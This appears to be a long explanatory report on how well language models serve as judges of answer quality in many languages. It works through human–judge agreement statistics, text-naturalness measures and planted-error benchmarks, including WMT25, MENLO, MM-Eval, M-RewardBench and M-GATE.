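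| Questions | Probability that the judge ranks A above B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 46 | 83% |
| 460 | 99.9% |

With these invented numbers, the same judge is barely better than chance on one question but almost never wrong over 460 questions. This is how one judge can score 0.95 for ranking models and 0.57 for single answers.

WMT25 had 46 rated questions in each of ten languages, but Kocmi and colleagues give one accuracy figure per judge for all the languages together. A developer who cares only about Hindi therefore cannot assume that a judge with a score of 0.95 would rank the models that reliably in Hindi.

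Averaging does not remove consistent preferences like those Anand found in English, so a biased judge could produce a stable but wrong ranking even with 460 questions.

A high system-level score therefore supports using a judge to choose between two models, if each model has several hundred graded answers and the gap is more than a few tenths of a point. It does not justify acting on single grades, for example to block a bad answer before the user sees it, pick the best of five drafts, or decide which answers a native speaker can skip. In the Kilimanjaro example, a developer could use the judge to find out which of two chatbots writes better Swahili overall, but not to decide whether a particular reply is good enough to send.

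### Summaries and constant top grades

The customer reviews in the summarisation task were often in several languages. For each target language, people graded 18 summaries from each of 17 models for faithfulness, coverage, naturalness and coherence. Results were ready for 12 languages.

The large judges ranked the models almost as well as they had on the open questions, with scores between 0.87 and 0.91, but none exceeded 0.51 on single summaries. GPT-4.1 gave a perfect 7 to nearly all the outputs of four to nine models, depending on the criterion. Hada and colleagues had found similar generosity in GPT-4. If nine models get a 7 for almost everything, the order of the 36 pairs among them depends on the few summaries that scored lower.

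Yet GPT-4.1 had the best item-level scores of any judge for faithfulness (0.51) and coherence (0.54). One possible reason is that the measure ignores the level of the grades and counts a tie as correct when people also see a tie. A developer who wanted to know whether a summary deserved a 5 or a 7 would still learn little from this judge. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the good rankings may come from properties of the texts that the rubrics don't describe, and they question whether judge models are valid for this task at all.

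The human ratings also have weaknesses. The raters were proficient in the target language and in English, but not necessarily in the languages of the reviews, so they relied on English translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash. A mistranslation could make a faithful summary look wrong or hide a real error.

With only 18 summaries per model, the raters' scores often could not distinguish the models within one language. In nine of the 12 languages, the statistical analysis found only two groups, Mistral 7B and all the other models, and in Italian it found no difference. The human ranking that the judges had to match is therefore reliable only when averaged over all 12 languages.

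On the translation task, the judges also scored higher for ranking systems than for grading single passages. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 for ranking and 0.49 for grading, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.82 and 0.36.

### A test in Bashkir

Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia written in Cyrillic, has little text for training models, unlike most languages in these comparisons. Arabov and Khaybullina (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, had three native speakers grade 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence and language correctness. Three open judge models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (pollux-judge-7b, M-Prometheus-7B and saiga_llama3_8b) graded on the same criteria.

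| Criterion | Agreement among the three speakers (Krippendorff's alpha) | Correlation between judges and speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Coherence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Language correctness | 0.77 | 0.16 (not significant) |

The judges probably could not tell good Bashkir from bad, which would explain the low figure of 0.16. Disagreement among the speakers cannot explain it, because they agreed with one another on language correctness as well as they did on grammar.

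The judges' averages for the six models that had written the texts also covered a narrower range than the speakers', 1.89 to 2.89 compared with 1.16 to 3.82. For language correctness, the speakers gave YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B an average of 3.82 and GPT-2 base, a far smaller and older model, 2.33. The judges gave them 2.56 and 2.66. A developer who saw only the judges' grades would have concluded that the two models wrote about equally correct Bashkir.

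As at WMT25, the judges were better at ranking models than at grading texts, but only on some criteria. Going by the published averages for the six models, the judges ranked 14 of the 15 pairs in the same order as the speakers did for grammar and 13 for coherence, but only eight for language correctness, about as many as expected by chance. Averaging over many texts helps only if the individual grades contain some information.

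The judges still disagreed with the speakers in pairwise comparison. They preferred Mistral-7B in 53 percent of its comparisons and YandexGPT in 44 percent of its own, although the speakers rated YandexGPT clearly higher on all three criteria. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that the judges favoured longer texts, but they did not control for length. Their claim that pairwise comparison reversed the order from direct scoring is true only for grammar. Averaged over the three criteria, the judges' direct grades were practically the same, at 2.61 for YandexGPT and 2.62 for Mistral-7B.

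It is unclear how much of this failure is due to the language. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters also did poorly at WMT25, where most of the languages had far more training data. A much larger judge might do better in Bashkir, but the study did not include one. The sample of 100 texts is also small. The 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.04 to 0.35, so a weak relationship is still possible, and the result for coherence may not really be different.

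### Judge models of 2026

*Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), a study of translations tailored to a particular audience, reports a more encouraging result. Its judge, Gemini-3-Flash, received the source text, the instruction and the translation. The judge's ratings correlated with those of native speakers at more than 0.86 in French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or more in Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Two standard automatic scores for translation, COMET and ChrF++, reached only 0.27 to 0.62. Adding a reference translation to the judge's prompt made little difference.

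Krippendorff's alpha was also high, at more than 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.63 for the other three languages. Alpha falls when a judge grades everything too high or too low, so Gemini-3-Flash seems to have matched the level of the human ratings as well as their order. It did so even in Khmer and Javanese, which have much less text available than French, so poor results in such languages are not inevitable.

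The study compares these correlations with the 0.48 typical between two human raters using the same method, but the comparison does not show that the judge is better than people. If two raters correlate at 0.48 because each makes independent random errors, even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with either at only √0.48, or about 0.69. A correlation above 0.86 therefore suggests that the human ratings in this study were more consistent than usual, perhaps because the translations differed more in quality. The judge can also check a translation against its source text, which it cannot do with an answer to an open question.

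The next edition of the WMT task, the *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* of October 2026, relied on judge models for part of its official results. It covered 24 languages and was limited to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its findings paper is subtitled *Small models are not yet polyglots* (Schmidtová, Artemova and colleagues, 2026). The organisers had announced a mix of automatic and human evaluation. For open questions, the official score was the share of explicit requirements that an answer met, as decided by a majority vote of three judge models.

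*Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026), by one participating team, describes that score. The team's system scored 91.4 in English, 65.9 in Turkish and 47.8 in Finnish. The team had also graded the system's answers from 1 to 5 with its own judge, Gemma-4-31B. The two methods are quite different, but their rankings of the ten languages agreed on 42 of 45 pairs.

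This is agreement among the four judge models, not agreement with people. The system may write worse Finnish than English, but the judges may also all be poor at reading Finnish. Only Finnish speakers could tell these explanations apart.

The same applies to the gain that Sant and colleagues measured from their training method. The method raised the average grade given by Gemma-4 from 3.60 to 3.88 over 1,000 answers, with a 95 percent interval of 0.13 to 0.43 for the difference. The interval shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions, but it does not account for mistakes that Gemma-4 makes every time. Sant and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check Gemma-4's grades against human ratings, and they treat the grades as diagnostic evidence only.

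### Too few raters, and fewest where they are needed most

A comparison between judges and people is only as reliable as the human grades. Arabov and Khaybullina had three raters for every text and reported how well they agreed, so their results can show that the judges did worse than people. Kocmi and colleagues do not give a comparable figure for their open questions. A judge scoring 0.57 would be close to human performance if two raters matched on only 65 percent of pairs, but far behind if they matched on 90 percent. Without a second set of human grades for the same answers, it is impossible to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the judge.

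Small samples make it hard to compare judges or languages. The Bashkir study had only 9 to 23 texts from each model, and its speakers could not reliably separate Mistral-7B from Phi-3-mini. Halving the width of the interval around a correlation takes about four times as many texts. For Bashkir alone, with one group of judges, that would require 400 texts and 1,200 sets of grades from three people.

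Native speakers who can do this work are hardest to recruit for the languages in which the reliability of judge models is most in doubt. The two lowest-resource languages at WMT25, Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal) and Maasai (spoken in Kenya and Tanzania), appeared only in the translation task. For the automatic ranking in both languages, the organisers used chrF++ instead of judge models, because nobody had established that judge models' scores were reliable there. chrF++ counts the characters and words that a translation shares with a human reference.

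Open questions have no reference text to compare answers with. In the 2026 test set, the votes of three judge models determined the official scores for open questions in languages including Bhojpuri, Yoruba, Haitian Creole and Central Kurdish.

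## Ratings and text statistics for fluency and naturalness

At WMT25, the judges had their lowest item-level scores on naturalness. Naturalness is hard to judge partly because a text can be fully grammatical and still sound foreign.

### Grammatical but foreign-sounding

*Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Chinese essay that Llama 3.1 wrote about a table tennis contest. Near the end, the model wrote "shènglìzhě bèi xuānbù chūlái", word for word "winner [passive marker] announce out", or "the winner was announced". The grammar is correct, but Chinese writers rarely use this expression. They use the passive far less than English writers do, and here it sounds too formal. After extra training on native Chinese essays, the model instead wrote that the fastest player had won.

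In other cases no single sentence sounds odd, but the text uses a few ordinary words too rarely. Readers would probably notice a strange word but miss this. Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, found that frequent use of "auch" ("also") is a strong sign of native German, while "äußerst" ("extremely") is a sign of translation. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B mostly avoided "äußerst", but their use of "auch" was closer to that of translated texts.

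### Measuring the distance from native text

Guo and colleagues asked whether native speakers could have written a collection of texts, judged as a whole. They took 3,722 widely read Wikipedia entries available in English, Chinese and French, and had six open models describe each entry in each language. They then measured how much the models' texts differed from the Wikipedia texts in vocabulary and sentence structure.

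For vocabulary, they count how often each word occurs in the two collections, leaving out punctuation and digits, and calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m), where m = (p + q) / 2

Here p is a word's share of the native text, q is its share of the model's text, and the sums run over all words. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 if every word has the same share in both texts and 1 if the texts have no words in common. In a language with only two words, if native writers used each half of the time and a model used them 80 and 20 percent of the time, the divergence would be 0.07.

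For sentence structure, a parser (a program that analyses grammar) links each word to the word it depends on and labels it with its part of speech. In "he was released", both "he" and "was" depend on "released". The comparison of two sentences then has three rounds:

1. Count the matching labels, such as a verb in each sentence.
2. Add to each label those of the directly linked words, giving for example "verb linked to a pronoun and an auxiliary", and count the matches again.
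3. Repeat the step, so that each label also takes in words two links away.

More matches mean a higher similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance between the collections, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = (average similarity among native sentences) + (average similarity among model sentences) − 2 × (average similarity between native and model sentences)

For example, if the three averages were 0.40, 0.50 and 0.35, D would be 0.20. D would be 0 if the model's sentences resembled native ones as much as the sentences within each group resembled one another.

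### An English accent in Chinese and French

The table gives both distances as percentages. The first row compares native texts with other native texts, and its distances are above zero partly because the texts cover different subjects.

| Text | English words | English structure | Chinese words | Chinese structure | French words | French structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 23.1 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 2.9 | 24.3 | 3.2 |
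| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.4 | 22.2 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 13.7 | 37.1 | 20.7 | 31.2 | 12.1 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.3 | 13.6 | 39.0 | 17.3 | 28.7 | 12.7 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.1 | 14.8 | 34.8 | 12.8 | 31.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.0 | 17.7 | 36.9 | 15.5 | 32.2 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 10.3 | 31.5 | 11.3 |

In English, the best model's vocabulary was almost as close to that of native texts as native texts were to each other. The gap was larger in French and largest in Chinese. Qwen1.5 was the least natural model in every language. Guo and colleagues write that this was true of the Qwen models as a group, which are made in China, but Qwen2 came second on both measures in French.

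The structural distances are harder to interpret. Every model was far from native structure even in English, so part of the distance must come from habits of machine writing unrelated to translation. Parsers also analyse some languages in finer detail than others, so a distance of 10 in Chinese is not comparable to a distance of 17 in English.

Counts of particular patterns are better evidence of English influence. Two patterns were more common in Llama 3.1's Chinese than in native Chinese, but less common than in native English. In 40,000 three-word sequences, the passive pattern in "he was released" occurred 175 times in native English, 10 times in native Chinese and 56 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Pairs of adjectives joined by "and" occurred 37, 4 and 22 times, respectively.

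All the models wrote more natural Chinese when the instruction was in Chinese than when an English instruction asked for Chinese, though the results for French were mixed. A test with English prompts may therefore underrate how natural the Chinese is that users in China see.

### From collections to single answers

These distances are of very little use for judging any one answer. At the rates above, a 400-word Chinese text by Llama 3.1 would contain an average of about 0.6 English-style passives, compared with about 0.1 in a native text of that length. More than half of the model's texts would contain none, while some native texts would contain one. To check the method, Guo and colleagues asked people to rate the naturalness of individual texts, but the raters found this hard.

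The method also does not measure meaning. Shuffling the words within every native text would make the texts unreadable but leave the vocabulary distance unchanged. The method needs a large collection of native texts on similar subjects and a reliable parser, which most low-resource languages lack.

Valentini and colleagues came closer to judging single texts. They trained a classifier for each of five languages to tell native texts from human translations, using features such as sentence length, function words and part-of-speech sequences. The German, Spanish, Greek and English classifiers were right more than 99 percent of the time on passages of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament debates. The Pashto classifier was right 87.5 percent of the time on text from Wikipedia.

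The classifier labelled 60.2 percent of Gemini's German passages and 37.6 percent of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6 and 34.7 percent. It labelled a smaller share of both models' passages as translated in Greek and Pashto, although these languages have less training data. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain fewer translated texts in these languages. However, a low share does not show that the writing is good, because a model could write poor Pashto that resembles neither native nor translated prose.

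A native speaker who checked German sentences labelled none of Gemini's as translated. This seems to contradict the classifier's results, but the speaker saw single sentences, not long passages. The sample was also small, probably seven or eight sentences per model and language judging by the published percentages, and zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30 percent. At most, this suggests that readers may miss patterns that show up in word counts.

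### Comprehensibility and grammar as separate questions

The naturalness scale at WMT25 combined comprehensibility and grammar in one grade. *SEAHORSE* (2023), a dataset of 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, separates the two. Raters first saw only the summary and answered whether they could read and understand it. If they could not, they skipped the remaining questions. Otherwise they answered questions about repetition and grammar, and only then saw the source article and judged the content. This order kept mistakes in content from influencing the answers about language.

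| Source of the summaries | Comprehensible | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 97% | 91% |
| PaLM 540B, trained on the task | 98% | 90% |
| PaLM 540B, given one example | 88% | 79% |
| mT5 small (300M) | 86% | 73% |
| mT5 small, barely trained | 71% | 59% |

The grammar figures appear to count skipped questions as failures. If so, 12 percent of the summaries by PaLM with one example failed the first question, on comprehensibility, and about 9 percent were comprehensible but not clearly grammatical. One Russian summary in the dataset has a verb in the wrong aspect (the form that separates completed from ongoing actions), but the rater could still understand it. A developer might tolerate some errors like this in a chatbot, but probably not answers that users can't understand.

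Raters did not agree reliably on grammar even when it had its own question. Two raters gave the same answer 89 percent of the time, but most answers were "yes", so they would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, was only 0.35, the lowest of the six questions, compared with 0.49 for comprehensibility. A 13-billion-parameter mT5 model trained on the ratings also did worse on grammar, where its scores correlated with the raters' answers at 0.45, compared with 0.52 for comprehensibility.

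### Ratings in 47 language varieties

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer and much broader dataset of 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, with 81,014 human annotations. The answers come from GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick with and without web search, and Gemini 1.5 with search. At least three people graded each pair, scoring each answer from 1 to 5.

The prompts began as English templates with gaps for a nationality, country or holiday. Native speakers from each region translated them and filled the gaps with local names. One template is a question about how to politely request a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. Using the same templates makes the languages easier to compare, but Whitehouse and colleagues acknowledge that questions written independently in each language would better reflect how its speakers structure a conversation.

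Each prompt tests one of four qualities. Fluency covers grammar, coherence, word choice and clarity. Tone is about whether an answer is helpful, insightful, engaging and fair, and localised tone about whether its politeness, humour and expressions suit the place. The fourth is local factual accuracy. In shortened form, the fluency rubric reads:

| Grade | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Many errors, hard to understand, disconnected ideas, often the wrong words or regional variants |
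| 2 | Understandable in parts, some grammatical errors, awkward or repetitive |
| 3 | Understandable, no major errors, but plain sentences and little nuance |
| 4 | Correct, clear and easy to read, with varied sentences |
| 5 | Natural and well organised, with excellent word choice and nothing superfluous |

This rubric is more precise than a bare scale, but it still combines comprehensibility, grammar and style. A correct answer in short, simple sentences could get a 3, even if a user with little schooling would prefer it. The rubric also includes capitalisation, which does not exist in Hindi, Arabic or Thai, and counts bullet points as a strength, although they are a matter of layout.

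### Why the raters agreed so well

Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings was 0.84. Whitehouse and colleagues compare this with 0.54 for PARIKSHA, the 2024 study of ten Indian languages. More detailed guidelines probably explain part of the difference. In a pilot with five languages, even the researchers could not reliably agree with one another about localised tone, so they rewrote the prompts and guidelines. After the rewrite, the share of rating pairs for localised tone that were within one point of each other rose from 75 to 84 percent, although in Italian it fell from 79 to 71 percent.

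Training and selection must have helped too. Raters practised on examples the researchers had already graded, and had to reach 80 percent accuracy. This training makes people apply a rubric in the same way, but it may also replace their own sense of what sounds natural with the researchers' view.

The two figures are not strictly comparable either. PARIKSHA used a scale from 0 to 2, and its figure may come from a statistic that counts only identical ratings as agreement.

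The same paper also reports a figure that suggests weaker agreement: over all languages and qualities, 80 percent of rating pairs were within one point, so one in five was at least two points apart. With the reported standard deviation of 1.2, an alpha based on squared differences could then be at most about 0.72. The paper's alpha and the 80 percent figure may therefore come from different sets of ratings, or the paper may use a different version of alpha.

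### How well judge models matched the ratings

Whitehouse and colleagues gave judge models the rubric and both answers, and asked them to grade each answer. The table shows how often the model's two grades led to the same result as the human grades (first answer better, second better or a tie), and how often a single grade matched the human grade exactly.

| Judge | Fluency: same result | Fluency: exact grade | Tone: same result | Tone: exact grade | Localised tone: same result | Localised tone: exact grade |
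|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 66% | 46% |
| o3 | 60% | 44% | 67% | 36% | 65% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 46% | 70% | 43% | 64% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 46% | 67% | 43% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 27% | 60% | 31% | 51% | 34% |
| Llama 4 Scout, trained on these ratings | 67% | 57% | 71% | 55% | 65% | 53% |

Across these three qualities, all the judges without special training agreed with people least often on fluency and most often on tone. They did even worse on local factual accuracy. Human grades for fluency were higher than those for tone, with an average of 4.0 compared with 3.5, and closer together, so the differences the judges had to find were probably smaller. GPT-4o was also grading some of its own answers.

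Alpha was between 0.80 and 0.86 for the eight untrained judges, about as high as among people, although these judges gave the exact grade only 30 to 44 percent of the time. Alpha may be this high because the calculation included the grades of several human raters, who agreed with one another. The percentages are a safer guide to what a developer can expect from a judge.

The judges' written reasons also suggest that their fluency grades may partly measure how moving a text is. In one example, they graded the fluency of two appeals for donations for a sick dog. GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B, all using the rubric, found no serious language errors in either, but gave one a 4 and the other a 5, partly because the higher-scoring one was more emotional and personal. Qwen3-32B also praised that appeal's "personalized placeholders", such as a gap for the dog's name.

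### Turkish at 82 percent, Bengali at 38

Results also varied greatly between languages. For a Qwen3-4B judge trained on the dataset, the share of correct results over all four qualities was:

| Language variety | Same result as people |
|---|---|
| Turkish | 82% |
| Chinese (Taiwan) | 82% |
| Indonesian | 81% |
| Swahili (Kenya) | 72% |
| Urdu | 69% |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 41% |
| US English | 41% |
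| Australian English | 39% |
| Bengali | 38% |

The amount of training data cannot explain this order, since the judge scored far higher on Swahili than on US English. These scores don't establish that the judge reads Swahili better, because there were only about 38 test pairs per variety. With so few pairs, even a judge that was right 60 percent of the time in every language would probably score anywhere from about 42 to 78 percent by chance alone.

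The actual scores vary more than that, so some of the differences are probably real. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 67 to 91 percent for Turkish and 23 to 56 percent for Bengali. An untrained Llama 4 Scout showed a similar gap on the same pairs, with 79 percent for Turkish and 37 percent for Bengali. But the gap may come from the pairs rather than the language. If the two answers are nearly equal in quality, or if people often declared a tie, the result is harder for any judge to predict.

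### Whose language counts as native

All these measures depend on whom the researchers chose as native speakers. Guo and colleagues' standard is Wikipedia prose, which is more formal than casual conversation. They also converted Chinese entries in traditional characters to simplified ones, so their "native Chinese" probably includes writers from Taiwan and Hong Kong as well as mainland China.

Whitehouse and colleagues treat major regional varieties separately. This matters because "autocarro", the normal word for "bus" in Portugal, sounds foreign in Brazil, where people say "ônibus". Their fluency rubric lists frequent use of the wrong regional variant as a major failure. But their 47 varieties don't cover every regional difference. The Swahili raters represent Kenya, and readers in Tanzania might judge the Kilimanjaro answer differently. It is also doubtful that Modern Standard Arabic has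 native speakers, because people learn it mainly at school and speak a regional variety at home.

The dataset also includes Hindi, Urdu and Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters, where words have no single standard spelling. Hindi speakers write the word for "not" as "nahi" or "nahin", and a judge would be wrong to treat either as an error.

Llama 4 Scout matched the human result on 28 percent of Egyptian pairs before training and 94 percent after it, with only about a hundred training pairs per variety. The judge more likely picked up a simple pattern in how these raters used the scale than learned to assess Egyptian Arabic, so the Egyptian results call for particular caution.

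Fluency is also harder to rate when people ordinarily mix languages. A Hindi speaker might write "meeting kal hai" ("the meeting is tomorrow"). Replacing "meeting" with the Hindi word "baithak" would pass a strict language check but could sound stiff between colleagues. The fluency rubric does not mention mixing, so raters and judges have to decide for themselves how to treat it. Whitehouse and colleagues start from the linguist Allan Bell's idea that speakers adjust their style to their audience. A developer can apply this idea by stating in the rubric who will read the answer, where they live, and how much English they normally use.

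## Tests with planted errors and known better answers

Native speakers' ratings are slow to collect, and raters often disagree. Another way to test a judge is to show it pairs of answers in which the researcher knows one is worse, and count how often it prefers the better one. For example, a researcher could take a correct version of the Kilimanjaro reply and make three copies, changing "Tanzania" to "Kenya" in the first, changing "mrefu" to "kirefu" in the second, and putting the last sentence into English in the third. Each copy, paired with the original, tests whether the judge detects one kind of fault. A judge that guesses will pick the original half the time.

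These tests don't require people to rate the judge's verdicts afterwards, but the planted error must be a real error in the language being tested, and the original answer must not contain a worse one. Translating an English test can break both conditions, because the translator may introduce an error into the better answer or fix the one in the worse answer. If two English sentences differ only in a grammatical error, their Swahili translations would probably both be correct.

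### MM-Eval: pairs built for each language

Son, Yoon and colleagues (2024) limited their use of translation in *MM-Eval* for this reason. Their 4,981 pairs cover 18 languages, including Swahili, Basque and Galician.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Languages | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1,970 | 11 | Correct solution to a maths problem by Qwen2.5-72B | Wrong solution by the same model |
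| Chat | 444 | 7 | Reply that people ranked higher | Reply that people ranked lower |
| Linguistics | 450 | 6 | Correct answer about rhymes, alphabetical order or words that sound alike | Incorrect answer |
| Language mixing | 1,203 | 7 | Answer by GPT-4o, checked by the researchers | Same answer with words from other languages inserted |
| Safety | 914 | 10 | Refusal of a harmful request | Harmful answer, translated by Google Translate |

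They tested seven judge models and five reward models, which are trained to score answers numerically, mostly for use in training other models. GPT-4 chose the better answer in 75 percent of all pairs, GPT-4o in 70 percent and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 51 percent. Average accuracy in low-resource languages was 12.8 percent lower than in English on the linguistics pairs and 18.4 percent lower on the safety pairs.

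Judge accuracy on the reasoning pairs was higher in low-resource languages. Son and colleagues think Qwen's wrong solutions were persuasive in high-resource languages but clumsy, and so easier to spot, in low-resource ones. A judge can therefore score similarly in two languages because the errors in one are more obvious, even if it reads that language less well.

The safety pairs are also hard to interpret because judges may have treated refusals as unhelpful, which has little to do with how well they read the language. Most judges preferred the harmful answer to the refusal more than half the time, even though the harmful answer was also less fluent.

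The language-mixing pairs are the most useful for testing language fidelity. In each pair, one answer is a copy of the other with foreign words inserted. GPT-4o failed to prefer the clean answer in about 30 percent of pairs, while the open judge Self-Taught-Evaluator-Llama3.1-70B failed in only 2 percent. A judge can therefore catch inserted foreign words, but a developer cannot assume that a generally strong model will.

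### Grades that drift towards the middle

A separate part of MM-Eval uses pointwise scoring of reading tests in 122 languages. A good test has a passage, a question and answer choices that belong together. A bad test combines these parts from different tests, so the question has nothing to do with the passage. In languages with fewer resources, judges gave the good tests lower grades and the bad tests higher ones.

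Prometheus2-8x7B, an open model trained as a judge, gave one good test a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, where its feedback was that the question was "disconnected from the passage". It gave a scrambled test a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic, with feedback that the question was clear. Judges scored only bad texts too high here, which complicates the earlier finding that they score too high in low-resource languages.

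Son and colleagues summarise the effect in a language consistency index:

LCI = (1/N) × Σ (gap in language i / largest gap in any language)

The gap is the average grade for good texts minus the average for bad ones, and N is the number of languages. If the gap is 4 points in English, 3 in Hindi and 1 in Amharic, the index is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.67. The GPT judges scored near or above 0.8, while open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. The index compares a judge's gap in each language only with that judge's largest gap, so a judge with a gap of half a point in every language would score 1.0.

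### M-RewardBench: an English test in 23 languages

*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translates RewardBench, an English benchmark, into 23 languages. It has about 2,900 pairs per language on chat, safety and reasoning. A smaller set for Chinese and German contains better and worse translations.

Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate, then had people evaluate the translations and removed items whose prompts had several errors or depended on concepts specific to English. Son and colleagues mention only the machine translation. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions only the human checking, calling the translations "expert-verified".

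Native speakers also judged which answer was better in a sample of pairs. Before the clean-up, they agreed with the original English label in 84 percent of Hindi pairs, 87 percent of Indonesian pairs and 80 percent of Spanish pairs. Afterwards, they agreed in 94, 95 and 98 percent. Part of this rise came from discussions with the speakers, many of whom had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The final figures therefore reflect both better translations and agreement on how to judge the safety pairs.

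General-purpose language models used as judges scored on average 3 percentage points lower in other languages than in English, and the worst lost 6. Other types of reward model lost more than 8 points on average and up to 13. The seven general-purpose models in the overall top ten lost an average of 1.7 points on ordinary chat pairs but 6.1 on difficult ones, so an average over easy and difficult pairs can hide most of the weakness.

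Some of the gap may come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker translation model, scores fell by 1 to 3 points, which is similar to the judges' average loss outside English. Nobody tested whether professional human translations would reduce that loss.

RECON, a test set released with the Hercule judge in 2024, has 500 instructions in six languages, with human scores for the answers. These scores can be used to check whether a judge's grades are too high or too low, which isn't possible with pairs of answers where only the better one is known.

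### Newer scores on the same tests

Zhang and colleagues tested newer models on both benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. mR3-Qwen3-8B is a version of Qwen3-8B trained to judge answers in many languages.

| Judge | RewardBench, English | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | MM-Eval, English | MM-Eval, Swahili | MM-Eval, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0 | 85.8 | 78.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 |
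| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 68.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8 | 86.1 | 86.5 | 74.2 | 71.8 |
| mR3-Qwen3-8B | 90.1 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 77.5 | 75.8 |

The gap to English has almost closed on M-RewardBench, but all four judges still scored at least 12 points lower in Swahili and Telugu than in English on MM-Eval. The choice of languages probably explains part of the difference between the benchmarks, because M-RewardBench includes neither Swahili nor Telugu. No type of MM-Eval pair covers all 18 languages, so the English average may also include tasks that the Swahili and Telugu averages lack.

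The language-mixing pairs remained difficult. GPT-4o chose the clean answer in 65 percent of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 70 percent and mR3-Qwen3-8B in 67 percent. mR3-Qwen3-8B's extra training as a multilingual judge did not help on these pairs, since the original Qwen3-8B scored 68 percent.

Scores from different papers are not safely comparable. For GPT-4o, Son and colleagues reported 82.9 percent on the reasoning pairs and 37.6 percent on safety, while Zhang and colleagues reported 55.3 and 75.2 percent. The overall scores hide these differences because they are only two points apart. The prompts or model versions may have differed.

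### Hard grammar questions in 30 languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can tell correct sentences from incorrect ones. It covers 53 models from 13 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 82 configurations with different reasoning settings. The 30 languages range from English, German and Japanese, through Tamil, Basque and Khmer, to very low-resource ones such as Kinyarwanda, Fijian and Dzongkha.

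Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences designed to fool models. "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" ("We were supposed to go to Thailand") has the wrong Finnish case ending, for example, and should end in "Thaimaahan". Selection had three steps:

1. The linguist ran each sentence through Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.1. It qualified only if at least two of them misjudged it.
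2. The other two linguists checked the sentence and its label, and either could reject it. About 83 percent passed.
3. Burkert and colleagues kept 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences per language, favouring those that had fooled the most models.

The models then saw one sentence at a time, with an English prompt asking whether it had any grammar or spelling issues, and answered yes or no. The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

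MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of incorrect sentences the model flagged and FN the number it missed. TN is the number of correct sentences it accepted and FP the number it wrongly flagged. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect model and about 0 for one that guesses. On average, models flagged 44 percent of the incorrect sentences and accepted 54 percent of the correct ones. For 100 sentences, half of them incorrect, TP = 22, FN = 28, TN = 27 and FP = 23, which gives an MCC of −0.02.

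That is also the score of the median model. Even in their best configurations, 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 0.36, and Claude Fable 5 was the only other model above 0.3. They flagged 78 and 72 percent of the incorrect sentences, respectively.

Burkert and colleagues conclude that models lean towards accepting errors. Missed errors outnumbered false alarms by about 1.2 to one, but on average models also flagged 46 percent of the correct sentences, a slightly higher share than of the incorrect ones. The linguists' experience is better evidence for this conclusion, because in most languages they found it harder to write correct sentences that models would flag than incorrect ones that models would accept.

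The same models scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on a sample of sentences that linguists had validated but not chosen for difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, compared with 0.36 on the sentences chosen for difficulty, and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort scored 0.90, compared with 0.18. The scores on the difficult sentences therefore do not show how models handle everyday mistakes.

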